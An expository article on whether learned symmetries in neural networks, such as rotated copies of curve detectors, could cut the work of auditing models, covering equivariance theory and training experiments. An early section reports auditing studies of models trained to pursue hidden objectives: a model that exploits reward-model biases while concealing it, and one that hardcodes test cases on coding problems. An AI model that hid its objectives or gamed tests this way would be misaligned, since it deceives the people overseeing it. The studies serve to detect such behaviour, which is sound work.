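# Using learned symmetries to reduce the work of auditing neural networks

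## What a learned symmetry is and how it could save an auditor work

A trained neural network has a learned symmetry when it contains several transformed copies of one internal component, the wiring of the copies matches, and nobody designed the repetition. In the standard example, an image-recognition network with a neuron that detects a curve in one orientation often has other neurons that detect the same curve rotated by various angles, and each neuron's connections are a rotated version of the others'. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogued such copies in an image classifier called InceptionV1 in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They compared this to a computer program with the same function pasted in many places, where a reader who recognises the copies needs to understand the function only once.

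Auditors inspect AI models for unwanted properties, but a large model has far more components than anyone has time to examine. If the copies match, an auditor could study one and apply the result to the rest.

### What an auditor looks at

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights set during training, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total to get its activation. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a neuron or a direction in the space of a layer's activations responds to. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that carry out a computation, such as detecting a circle from the outputs of several curve detectors.

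According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which works as long as few of them are active at the same time. A single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features while using only a few of them at once. The rebuilt activations lose some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

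In a mechanistic audit, the auditor inspects a model's internal computation to establish whether the model has some unwanted property. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Marks and colleagues built a language model with a planted objective for their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and this model is a test case for both kinds of audit. Three of the four human teams that investigated it found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

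Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited a version of this model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training had included invented documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, supposedly share. Some biases were harmless, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, like an aversion to sending people to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

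The auditor in this experiment was an AI agent. It could talk to the target and read its activations through a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations along the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a case of known reward-model bias. The descriptions often contain false details about the text, but they led agents to the root cause without access to the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected the quirks.

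That audit did not use symmetry. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two general problems that make symmetry relevant: audits take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to know afterwards whether they caught everything.

Making a model's internals easier to inspect would not automatically make audits better, though. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools and set it on 56 models with hidden behaviours. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0%, and it was a black-box tool, in which a helper model writes many passages for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised detection from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools reached 14 or 15. So looking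 inside a model is not yet the obvious choice for finding a problem. The better argument for it concerns the second problem, coverage. No finite set of test conversations can rule out a behaviour that appears only in some unforeseen situation, but an auditor who had examined all the relevant parts of the network might be able to.

### Ten curve detectors

Mathematicians describe symmetry with groups, which are sets of transformations that can be combined and undone. For example, the rotations by multiples of 36 degrees form a group with ten members, including the rotation by zero. A turn of 36 degrees followed by one of 72 is a turn of 108, which is also in the group, and a further turn of 252 degrees undoes it.

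Now take ten neurons, curve 0 to curve 9, each of which detects the same curve 36 degrees further round than the last. Let x be a patch of an image, f(x) the list of the ten activations, and g one of the ten rotations. The detectors are equivariant if, for every g,

f(gx) = g f(x).

On the left-hand side, g turns the picture and then the network computes the activations. On the right, the network computes the activations from the original picture and then g shifts the list along. Using g for both operations often causes confusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) uses a separate symbol for each: f(ρ[g]x) = ρ′[g]f(x), where ρ acts on inputs and ρ′ on outputs.

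Suppose a picture of an arc produces an activation of 0.9 in curve 0, 0.3 in each of its neighbours, curves 1 and 9, and 0 in the others. If the family is equivariant, turning the arc by 36 degrees must produce 0.9 in curve 1, 0.3 in curves 0 and 2, and 0 in the others. An auditor who knows how the ten detectors respond to the arc in one position can therefore write down their responses in the other nine without running the network.

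Invariance is the special case in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so f(gx) = f(x). The sum of the ten activations is invariant because shifting the list does not change its total. A circle detector that weights all ten curve detectors equally is invariant for the same reason.

A feature family is a set of features that are transformed copies of one another. Real families fit the equation only approximately. Olah and colleagues also count looser cases, including families with a missing member. They include pairs such as long-snouted and short-snouted dog detectors too, even though no simple operation on the picture turns one into the other.

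### From matching features to matching weights

Ten neurons could in principle respond in matching ways for ten different reasons. What would save an auditor work is a match in the mechanism, and the mechanism is in the weights. Write W(a → b) for the weight from neuron a in one layer to neuron b in the next, and let T be the operation that replaces each neuron with the next copy round, so that T(curve 3) is curve 4. The condition is

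W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The condition is that the weight between two neurons depends only on the relation between them. Olah and colleagues found that the weights of ordinary trained image networks approximately satisfy it in the circuits they examined.

Suppose ten curve detectors in one layer feed ten curve detectors in the next. There are 10 × 10 = 100 connections, so an auditor with no further knowledge has 100 weights to understand. If the condition holds, the weight from curve 0 to curve 0 equals the weight from curve 1 to curve 1, and so on through all ten. The weight from curve 0 to curve 1 likewise equals the weight from curve 1 to curve 2, and so on around to the weight from curve 9 to curve 0. The 100 weights fall into ten sets of ten equal weights, one set for each difference in orientation, so the auditor has 10 values to understand.

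With n copies on each side, n² connections reduce to n values, so larger families save proportionally more. More symmetry also saves more. If mirror images also behaved alike, a difference of +36 degrees would have the same value as −36 degrees, and the 10 values would become 6. If the sending neuron is invariant, T leaves it in place, so its ten connections to a family of ten all share one value.

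In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each of these "values" is a small grid of weights covering neighbouring positions in the image. The grid has to turn along with the neurons. A 36-degree turn on square pixels can only be approximate, so even a network that has learned the symmetry as well as it can will have some mismatch.

The weight condition also explains how equivariance passes from one layer to the next. Rotating the picture by 36 degrees shifts the first layer's activations along by one, so T(a) now has the activation that a had before. A neuron T(b) in the second layer receives this activation through the weight W(T(a) → T(b)), which by the condition equals W(a → b). T(b) therefore sums the same terms that b summed for the unrotated picture. If b and T(b) also have the same threshold, T(b) now has the activation that b had before, so the second layer's activations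 also shift along by one.

Olah and colleagues note that a network can be equivariant in many ways without containing transformed copies of neurons. So even if a model's outputs change predictably when its inputs are rotated, it may have no families of neurons for an auditor to exploit.

### Built-in symmetry, learned symmetry and parameter symmetry

Designers often build symmetry into a network on purpose. A convolutional network applies the same set of weights at every position in the image, so the weight condition holds for shifts of position by construction, and an auditor doesn't need to measure it. Olah and colleagues point out that this leaves researchers with one neuron per feature to study instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies, and they consider it a key reason why anyone can hope to understand InceptionV1 systematically. A generalisation called group convolution extends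 the method to rotations and other groups by tying together the right weights for whatever group the designer picks.

A learned symmetry is not guaranteed to be exact. If researchers train a fully connected network (one without the convolutional constraint) on images, its first layer learns many copies of the same striped-edge detectors at different positions, orientations and scales. The designer did not build in these copies, and no constraint keeps them equal, so how well they match has to be measured for each network, and possibly for each copy.

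Parameter symmetry differs from learned symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the table of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same function. Because this is true of every network, trained or random, an auditor can't use it to find out what a particular network has learned. With a learned symmetry, moving each neuron to the place of its next copy leaves the table of weights itself unchanged, at least approximately, which would almost never happen with a random table.

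The two are easy to confuse because "equivariance" is used for both. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) covers research that treats trained weights as data, where the word means that a change to a network's weights produces a corresponding change in output. For the curve detectors, the picture changes instead of the weights.

### The audit in three steps

An audit that relied on learned symmetry would go roughly like this:

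1. Find a feature family.
2. Study one member of it thoroughly.
3. Carry the conclusion over to the other members.

An auditor can find the family only if their tools can show it. For InceptionV1, people pored over neurons, which Olah and colleagues say took quite a bit of work. Sparse autoencoders are an uncertain substitute for this manual search. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they can fail on symmetric data in ways that are hard to detect from reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of their quality. The paper's alternative learns a set of invariant features and one transformation that models how activations change when the input changes. It reconstructed activations less accurately, but its features were more useful for later prediction tasks. An auditor using a standard autoencoder could therefore get accurate reconstructions and still have a feature list that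 misses the family.

In the second step, the auditor has to explain one member correctly, including what activates it and what it does to later layers. Sharkey and colleagues treat any such explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and an auditor can fail to follow up even on good evidence. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found a feature in it for the input and output formats of programming contests. The AI investigators saw the feature but kept asking generic coding questions. Errors are more serious when the auditor relies on symmetry, because a mistake about one detector is repeated for all ten.

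The last step assumes the weight condition holds for every member and every connection the conclusion depends on. Olah and colleagues warn that one unit may have slightly different wiring, and an audit that skipped that unit would miss the difference. The transformation must also preserve the conclusion. For example, "this detector excites detectors of the same orientation" carries over to the whole family, while "this detector responds to the top of a circle" is true of only one member.

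A computer can instantly compare all 100 weights with the pattern, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that they match. The auditor saves work by interpreting 10 values instead of 100, plus any weights that the comparison shows don't fit the pattern.

### The hope for very large models

An auditor can check a hundred connections without help, but a large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features. The idea is attractive because it might scale to models of that size. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the field's long-term aims, calls feature families "one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models". It compares a large model to a large database, which has too many entries for anyone to read but remains understandable because the entries follow a structure. Breaking activations into features is one way to make a network manageable.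 If there are too many features, the hope is to organise them into families.

In the note, Olah connects this to very ambitious safety claims, such as that a model will never lie. To support such a claim, researchers would want to go through a complete list of the model's features, and families might make that list short enough to use. Olah described everything in the note as "almost definitionally extremely speculative and uncertain". Most of the examples came from image models. The evidence from language models was limited, mainly to neurons that seemed to respond to a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in a particular language. Such neurons would form a family with two variables, token and language.

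Olah blamed superposition for the thin evidence. Overlapping features interfere least when they are mostly unrelated, so a network that packs its features efficiently would obscure any organisation they have. That explanation is now disputed. Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 work on curve detectors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that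 neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce.

If this is right, it would make a symmetry-based audit of a language model considerably more direct. The weight condition applies to the weights between neurons. The features of a sparse autoencoder have no weights between them, so an auditor who works with those features must first reconstruct how they influence one another. But even if each neuron is easy to read, an auditor would still have to read many of them, unless they come in families. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grow, but the number rises, and the largest model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

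## Theory: when training should produce a symmetric network

Feature families would shorten an audit only if training reliably produced them, and nobody has proved that it does for an ordinary network. The existing proofs cover related cases, such as the average of many networks or a network whose outputs are already exactly equivariant. An auditor can still use these proofs, because wherever one of their assumptions fails, the auditor has some reason to expect a copy that doesn't match.

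### Data augmentation and the average of many networks

Data augmentation is the usual way to teach a network a symmetry without building it in. Developers add transformed copies of the training examples and transform the labels to match. Augmentation is full if it applies every transformation in the group equally often to every example. An ensemble averages the outputs of many networks that share a design but start training from different random weights.

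Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that with full augmentation this average is equivariant at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Their proof assumes a finite group and infinitely wide networks, which make the mathematics of training much simpler. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, extended the result to networks of any width, continuous groups such as all rotations, and ordinary training on small random batches with random augmentation. Both results hold exactly for the average over all possible starting weights, which a real ensemble can only approximate.

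The argument is short. Write A for all of a network's weights and gA for the same weights after a transformation g, for example with every filter rotated. If both the picture and the filters rotate, the output is the old output, rotated:

f_gA(gx) = g f_A(x).

So the network gA does exactly as well on a rotated example as A does on the original. Full augmentation gives every rotation equal weight, so A and gA have the same total loss (the error that training is meant to reduce). The gradients then match too, and training from gA follows the same path as training from A, only rotated. Random starting weights drawn from the usual bell curve are as likely to be gA as A. At any later time, a network is therefore exactly as likely to occur as its rotated counterpart, and the departures from equivariance cancel when the ensemble averages over all these networks.

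Most of the assumptions are mild. The loss must be the same for a rotated answer to a rotated question as for the original pair, and the function that each neuron applies to its total must be compatible with the transformation. The architecture must also not be biased against the symmetry, meaning that any weights it allows must still be allowed after the transformation. Square filters satisfy this for quarter turns, but a filter with a lopsided outline doesn't. Nordenfors and Flinth compared the two in ensembles of 1,000 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They counted how many of the four quarter turns of an unfamiliar photograph got the same prediction as the unrotated one. The average was 3.89 with symmetric filters and 3.66 with lopsided ones. They couldn't fully explain why the average for lopsided filters was so high.

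### Why the members of the ensemble need not be symmetric

Nothing in this argument makes any one network equivariant. Suppose a network has just two weights, a and b, the symmetry swaps them, and the training loss is

(a + b − 1)² + ((a − b)² − 1)².

This loss is made up, but it meets the requirement that swapping a and b leaves it unchanged. The weights are symmetric only if a = b, and the best such setting is a = b = ½, with a loss of 1. The loss is 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1). Gradient descent ends at (1, 0) if a starts out larger than b, and at (0, 1) if b starts out larger. Half of the ensemble ends at each point, so the ensemble as a whole is symmetric even though none of its networks are.

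An auditor inspects one of those networks, which can be much less symmetric than the ensemble average. Gerken and Kessel measured this gap on networks trained to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn doesn't change its energy. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. The theorem also holds before training, when all the weights are random and no network contains a meaningful feature family. So an ensemble's equivariance isn't evidence that its members have learned anything about the symmetry.

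Augmentation may not push a single network towards symmetric weights. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, compared augmentation with building the symmetry in. Under similar assumptions about the architecture, and with training in infinitely small steps, an augmented network that starts with exactly equivariant layers keeps them. It can also come to rest at the same equivariant settings as a network with built-in symmetry, but some of those settings are unstable under augmentation. In the example above, a network with a = b built in settles at ½, while an augmented network moves away from that point after the slightest disturbance. Random starting weights also practically never satisfy a = b. Nordenfors and colleagues conclude that there may be no equivariant setting at which an augmented network would settle.

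### A single network wide enough to be its own ensemble

One kind of single network does become equivariant: a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its neurons' contributions, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. In that limit, the output depends only on how the neurons' weights are distributed. Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024), in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that this distribution stays symmetric throughout training if it starts symmetric and the data are symmetric, either naturally or through augmentation. The idea is the same as for ensembles, with neurons in place of networks.

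This is the closest thing to a theoretical prediction of feature families. In a symmetric distribution, each neuron's transformed copies are present at equal density, which Maass Martínez and Fontbona call weak invariance. Under strong invariance, the transformation leaves each neuron unchanged, as with the circle detector described earlier, so there are no copies to find. They constructed a task on which strongly invariant neurons cannot get near the lowest possible loss but a symmetric mixture of other neurons can, so a network needs families to do well on some tasks.

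The neurons in a real layer are only a finite sample from such a distribution, so a given neuron's copy may be inexact or absent. Maass Martínez and Fontbona trained networks of 5 to 5,000 neurons with two inputs and a symmetry that swapped them. The learned weights came closer to a symmetric distribution as the number of neurons grew. The proof also requires each neuron's output to be smooth and bounded. This excludes ReLU, the common activation function that leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

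### From an equivariant function to matching weights

If a trained network is exactly equivariant from input to output, for whatever reason, and its weights are identifiable, then each of its layers must be equivariant too. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*.

Reordering neurons within a layer changes a network's weights but not the function it computes, and some activation functions allow other changes like this. With tanh, an S-shaped function, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron leaves the network's function the same, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A network's weights are identifiable if changes of this kind are the only way to get the same function from different weights in the same architecture.

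For example, suppose a network with two inputs gives the same output when they are swapped, and one of its hidden neurons computes tanh(2x₁ + x₂). Swapping every hidden neuron's two incoming weights has the same effect as swapping the inputs, so the network with swapped weights computes the same function as the original. The swap turns this neuron into one that computes tanh(x₁ + 2x₂). If the weights are identifiable, the two networks can differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips. The original network must therefore already contain a second neuron that computes tanh(x₁ + 2x₂) and has the same output weight as the first, or the sign-flipped equivalent.

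The general proof does this for every transformation in the group, absorbing the input transformation into the first layer's weights and the output transformation into the last layer's. Identifiability then guarantees exactly one rearrangement of each hidden layer for each transformation. Because of this uniqueness, the rearrangements combine in the same way as the original transformations. Each layer satisfies the weight condition from the curve-detector example, with T as the rearrangement.

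The theorem has to allow for idle neurons. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example of a network that computes −2σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the activation function, and has a second hidden neuron σ(2x₁ + 3x₂) with an output weight of zero. The function is symmetric in the two inputs, although the second neuron isn't. Setting that neuron's incoming weights to zero makes the hidden layer symmetric without changing the function. The general result therefore says that some set of weights computing the same function has equivariant layers. The weights that training found may need cleaning up before their layers are equivariant.

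### What the theorem leaves open

Mathematicians have established identifiability, once idle and duplicate neurons are set aside, for networks with tanh, for a family of similar S-shaped functions and for some high powers. For deep ReLU networks there are only partial results. One obstacle is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons can carry a value through a layer as though the activation function weren't there. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has the same property. Consider

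ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(−2x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

This equals x₁ + x₂, which is symmetric, and all four neurons are active. But the network has a neuron for 2x₁ and none for 2x₂, so an auditor who inferred from the network's behaviour that both must exist would be wrong.

Shahverdi and colleagues found something like this in practice. They trained small networks on photographs and their mirrored copies and, in the second half of training, penalized the networks for breaking the mirror symmetry. With tanh in the first layer, the network encoded the symmetry through filters that were symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with its sign reversed. With GELU, a network trained to reproduce its input instead had many filters paired with their unmirrored negatives, as expected if it were bypassing the activation function. In another network, with eight attention heads (components that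 combine information from different parts of the input), two heads swapped roles when the picture was mirrored.

Large language models are outside the theorem's reach for now. Identifiability is unproved for deep networks with the standard form of attention, and the theorem does not cover skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. (The symmetry theorems that do exist for language models start from word statistics instead.)

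The requirement of exact equivariance is a bigger problem, because trained networks meet it only approximately. Experiments, including Bökman and Kahl's on ReLU networks, often find that approximately equivariant networks have approximately equivariant layers, but the theorem doesn't imply this. Suppose the idle neuron in the earlier example used tanh and had an output weight of 0.001 instead of zero. Swapping the inputs could then change the output by at most 0.002, so the function would be almost perfectly symmetric even though the neuron was as lopsided as before. A useful approximate theorem would have to bound how far the weights can deviate from symmetry when the outputs deviate only slightly, and this example suggests that any such bound would have to ignore neurons with little influence on the output.

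Shahverdi and colleagues also note that their result does not determine how the group acts on the hidden layers. The transformation might shuffle neurons among their copies, or leave every neuron in place because each is already invariant. Both cases satisfy the theorem, but an auditor can group neurons into families only in the first.

### When the data cover only part of a family

Full augmentation is a strong assumption, because real training data contain some things in every position and others in only a few. Perin and Deny (2024) give the example of a child who sees toys from all sides but heavy furniture from hardly any. Their paper, *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, examines whether a network extends a symmetry from the fully observed classes to the others.

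The first test used handwritten digits, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The training set contained every digit in all eight positions, except that one digit never appeared upright. Networks of three standard types were much less accurate on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Using more and smaller rotation steps did, but the improvement was gradual, with no point at which the networks seemed to learn rotation in general.

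Their explanation uses the same infinite-width limit as Gerken and Kessel. In that limit a network classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples, and the architecture fixes the measure of similarity in advance. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, each consisting of N rotated versions of one picture, and remove one version from training. If the similarities are regular enough, the error on the missing picture is

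ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

The λs come from arranging the pictures in a circle so that the classes alternate, then splitting the pattern of similarities around the circle into waves. Each λ is the strength of one wave. λ_N is the strength of the fastest wave, which switches between high and low at every step, as the labels do. An error below 1 means the network puts the picture in the right class.

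With N = 2, the formula is easy to work out by hand. If a picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.2 to its own upside-down version and 0.5 to each picture in the other class, the λs are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the error is about 2.5. The network scores the missing picture at −1.5 when the right answer is +1. It gets the class wrong because the missing picture is more similar to the other class than to its upside-down version, which was in the training set with the correct label. If the similarity to the upside-down version is 0.6 and the similarity to the other class is 0.1, the error drops to about 0.46 and the network gets the class right. It succeeds because the missing picture happens to be more similar to its own class, and the rotation itself plays no part.

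Perin and Deny's general finding is that a symmetry extends to a partly observed class if, under the architecture's measure of similarity, the classes are far enough apart and the observed positions are close enough together. A symmetry that the designer built in completely is guaranteed to extend even when these conditions fail. For example, a convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end treats every shifted version of a picture as identical, so its error on missing shifts is zero.

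All of this is consistent with the ensemble theorems. If even one position of one class is missing from the training set, rotating the set changes it. A and gA then have different losses, so the argument for the ensemble fails at the step where they must be equal.

How far the finding applies to large networks is uncertain. A network with a fixed measure of similarity learns no new features, but curve detectors are produced by feature learning. Perin and Deny found that ordinary small networks behaved much as the theory predicts on digits, but they don't rule out that networks that learn richer features can sometimes extend a symmetry. They also measured accuracy rather than weights. A class that a network misreads when rotated is a good place to look for mismatched wiring, but nobody has shown that these errors and mismatched wiring occur together.

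### Where exceptions should occur

With that caution, the first family members to check are those that the training data rarely contained in transformed versions, particularly if they resemble something from another class. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 can look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. An auditor with access to the training data could rank the members of a family by rarity and resemblance before examining the network, then study those that rank worst individually.

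Exceptions are also likely where the task breaks the symmetry. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes something close to a 9, so a digit classifier has to treat some half-turns as a change of class. A and gA again have different losses, so there is no longer any reason for the weights involved to match. An architecture that favours some directions has a similar effect, as the lopsided filters did. Exceptions are also a risk in narrow layers, because some copies may be missing when there are few neurons.

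Training does little to make a neuron match its symmetric copies if the neuron hardly affects the output, and testing is unlikely to reveal the mismatch. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ − 100) outputs zero unless its inputs are very large. The network could be exactly symmetric on every ordinary input, so an equivariance test that used only those inputs would not reveal the neuron. Comparing its incoming weights with those of its supposed copies would reveal any mismatch.

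## Training experiments: which symmetries networks learn

The ensemble theorems don't determine how symmetric any single trained network will be, so researchers train networks and measure their symmetry. Most experiments measure only the outputs, which can be equivariant even if the network has no feature families. A few also measure the intermediate layers.

### Two ways to measure a symmetry

The simplest test of a classifier is to transform an input and check how much the predictions change. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, used this invariance error:

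E = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(Ψ(xᵢ) ‖ Ψ(gⱼxᵢ)).

Ψ(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, the xᵢ are N test inputs, and the gⱼ are K transformations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities, q, is from another, p. It equals the sum of p ln(p/q) over the classes and is zero only if the lists are identical. If a network gives a picture 90% for "chair" and 10% for "table", and gives the rotated picture 60% and 40%, that pair contributes 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

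The Lie derivative measures how fast the output starts to change when a transformation begins. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, applied it to image classifiers. If gₜ is a rotation by a small angle t, then

Lf(x) = lim (t → 0) of [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx) − f(x)] / t.

The network processes the slightly rotated input, gₜ⁻¹ rotates the output back, and the formula compares the result with the original output. An output that should be invariant doesn't need to be rotated back. The local equivariance error is the squared size of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over many inputs. The chain rule splits this error into contributions from each layer, so researchers can trace which layers cause it.

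If the Lie derivative is zero for every input, the network is equivariant under rotations of any size. A zero at one input doesn't guarantee this, even for that input. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂² has Lie derivative 2x₁x₂ under rotation. This is zero at (1, 0), yet a quarter turn moves that point to (0, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 2.

Equivariance is harder to measure in hidden layers because the formula must specify how their activations should transform. A measure that assumes the activations only turn in place counts a shift of activity from one curve detector to the next as an error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that the resulting scores can be badly misleading. On a scale where lower means more equivariant, a version of the Lie-derivative measure gave 0.9999 to a network with exact built-in rotation symmetry and 0.2518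 to an untrained one. The untrained network scored well because its outputs barely depended on its inputs.

Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities between examples before and after the transformation, so it needs no assumption about how the transformation should permute the neurons. It ranked the two networks correctly. A score below the maximum rules out exact equivariance if the correct transformation of the features preserves distances, but a perfect score doesn't prove equivariance.

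### What small transformers learn

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested which symmetries a transformer, the type of network used for language models, can learn from a limited number of augmented examples. Their transformer was tiny, with two layers, one attention head per layer and about 51,000 parameters. Its inputs were point clouds, lists of the 3D coordinates of points on an object. The researchers trained it to classify the objects and measured its invariance error, but did not train it to reduce that error.

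The experiments covered nine groups of transformations. Four were basic groups that preserve angles: rotations, rotations with reflections, shifts, and uniform scaling. Another two combined rotations with shifts, and one of these also included scaling. The other three included stretches and shears, which distort angles.

A chair may stop looking like a chair if it is stretched enough, which would make the comparison unfair. One dataset therefore used five shapes that remain distinguishable under all nine groups: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. Stretching doesn't change the number of holes or pieces, or whether the tori are linked. A few augmented copies per object were enough for the network to learn the angle-preserving groups. The angle-distorting groups needed far more copies, and even then the network had lower accuracy and a higher invariance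 error.

Among the angle-preserving groups tested on ModelNet10, a standard collection of objects in ten categories, the network learned shifts and scaling with the fewest copies, needed more for rotations and reflections, and had the most trouble with combinations.

The difficulty with combinations is surprising because a network that is exactly invariant to rotations R and shifts t is also invariant to both together: f(tRx) = f(Rx) = f(x). Santos-Escriche and colleagues offer two likely explanations. Learned invariance is approximate, so small errors can compound, and combining rotations and shifts, which have three degrees of freedom each, gives six, which a fixed number of examples covers more thinly. They also raise the possibility that it is hard for the same attention components to meet several requirements at once. An auditor who has checked rotations and shifts separately should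 therefore still check them together.

The learned invariance extended beyond the training range. In one set of experiments, the network trained on rotations below 90 degrees, shifts below 1.5 units and enlargements below 1.5 times. It remained approximately invariant to rotations of 90 to 180 degrees, shifts of 1.5 to 3 units and enlargements of 1.5 to 2 times, though it was least invariant to shifts. On larger rotations and reflections, the transformer was almost as accurate as PointNet, which has special modules for realigning its input. The accuracy of DeepSets, which processes each point separately before adding up the results, fell almost to random guessing on larger shifts.

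These results fit Perin and Deny's finding that a symmetry extends to new positions when the architecture already treats them as similar. Attention seems to do this for rotations. In an attention layer, each point collects information from the others, weighted by scores of the form

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀBxⱼ / √d,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for two points, d is the number of activations per point and B is a matrix built from learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of xᵢ and xⱼ and the angle between them, and rotation changes neither. Training doesn't have to produce exactly this B. The layer converts each point's scores into weights that add up to one, and adding the same number to all of that point's scores leaves the weights unchanged. Only the differences between the scores have to survive a rotation. In a transformer trained with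 16 rotated versions of each object, the attention weights for new objects stayed nearly constant as the objects turned.

For shifts, the first layer's attention concentrated on a single landmark point, and the attention output pointed in the opposite direction to the layer's input. One would expect this if the network subtracts the landmark's position from the position of every other point. If the whole object moves by 2 units, the landmark does too, and the differences stay the same. The subtraction needs a skip connection, and networks without one could not both become invariant and solve the task. For scaling, a normalisation step brings activations to a standard size. In the second layer, the attention output was also large enough to make the part of the signal that still depended on scale negligible.

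None of these mechanisms requires transformed copies of a feature. A network that subtracts a landmark uses one procedure for all shifts. An auditor only has to understand that procedure, but a search for families of such copies would miss it.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained transformers on an equivariant task, predicting which way an object's surface faces at each point. The attention weights were again nearly invariant. Exact equivariance on every input would also require the matrix that carries information between points to be a multiple of the identity, but the learned matrix was not. The layer was approximately equivariant only on data like its training data. An auditor who compared its weights with the exact pattern would find a mismatch that hardly affects the output on ordinary inputs but might matter on unusual ones. This evidence comes from very small models, and the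 researchers have not yet tested the mechanisms by intervening on them inside a trained network.

### Architecture, augmentation and size

Convolutional networks have built-in equivariance to shifts, which researchers long credited for their success. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and lack this constraint, cast doubt on that explanation. Gruver and colleagues measured 410 image classifiers and found no significant difference in shift equivariance between the two types at the same accuracy. More accurate models of either type were more equivariant. Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of test digits, while six architectures designed for rotation had error rates of 0.68% to 2.28%.

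Convolutional networks lose some of their built-in symmetry through aliasing. A grid of pixels can't represent stripes finer than its spacing, so fine stripes show up as false coarse ones. These move by the wrong amount when the picture shifts. Downsampling causes aliasing, and so do activation functions, because they create detail too fine for the grid. Gruver and colleagues found that a filter designed to reduce aliasing improved the symmetry less than a larger model, more data or a better training recipe did.

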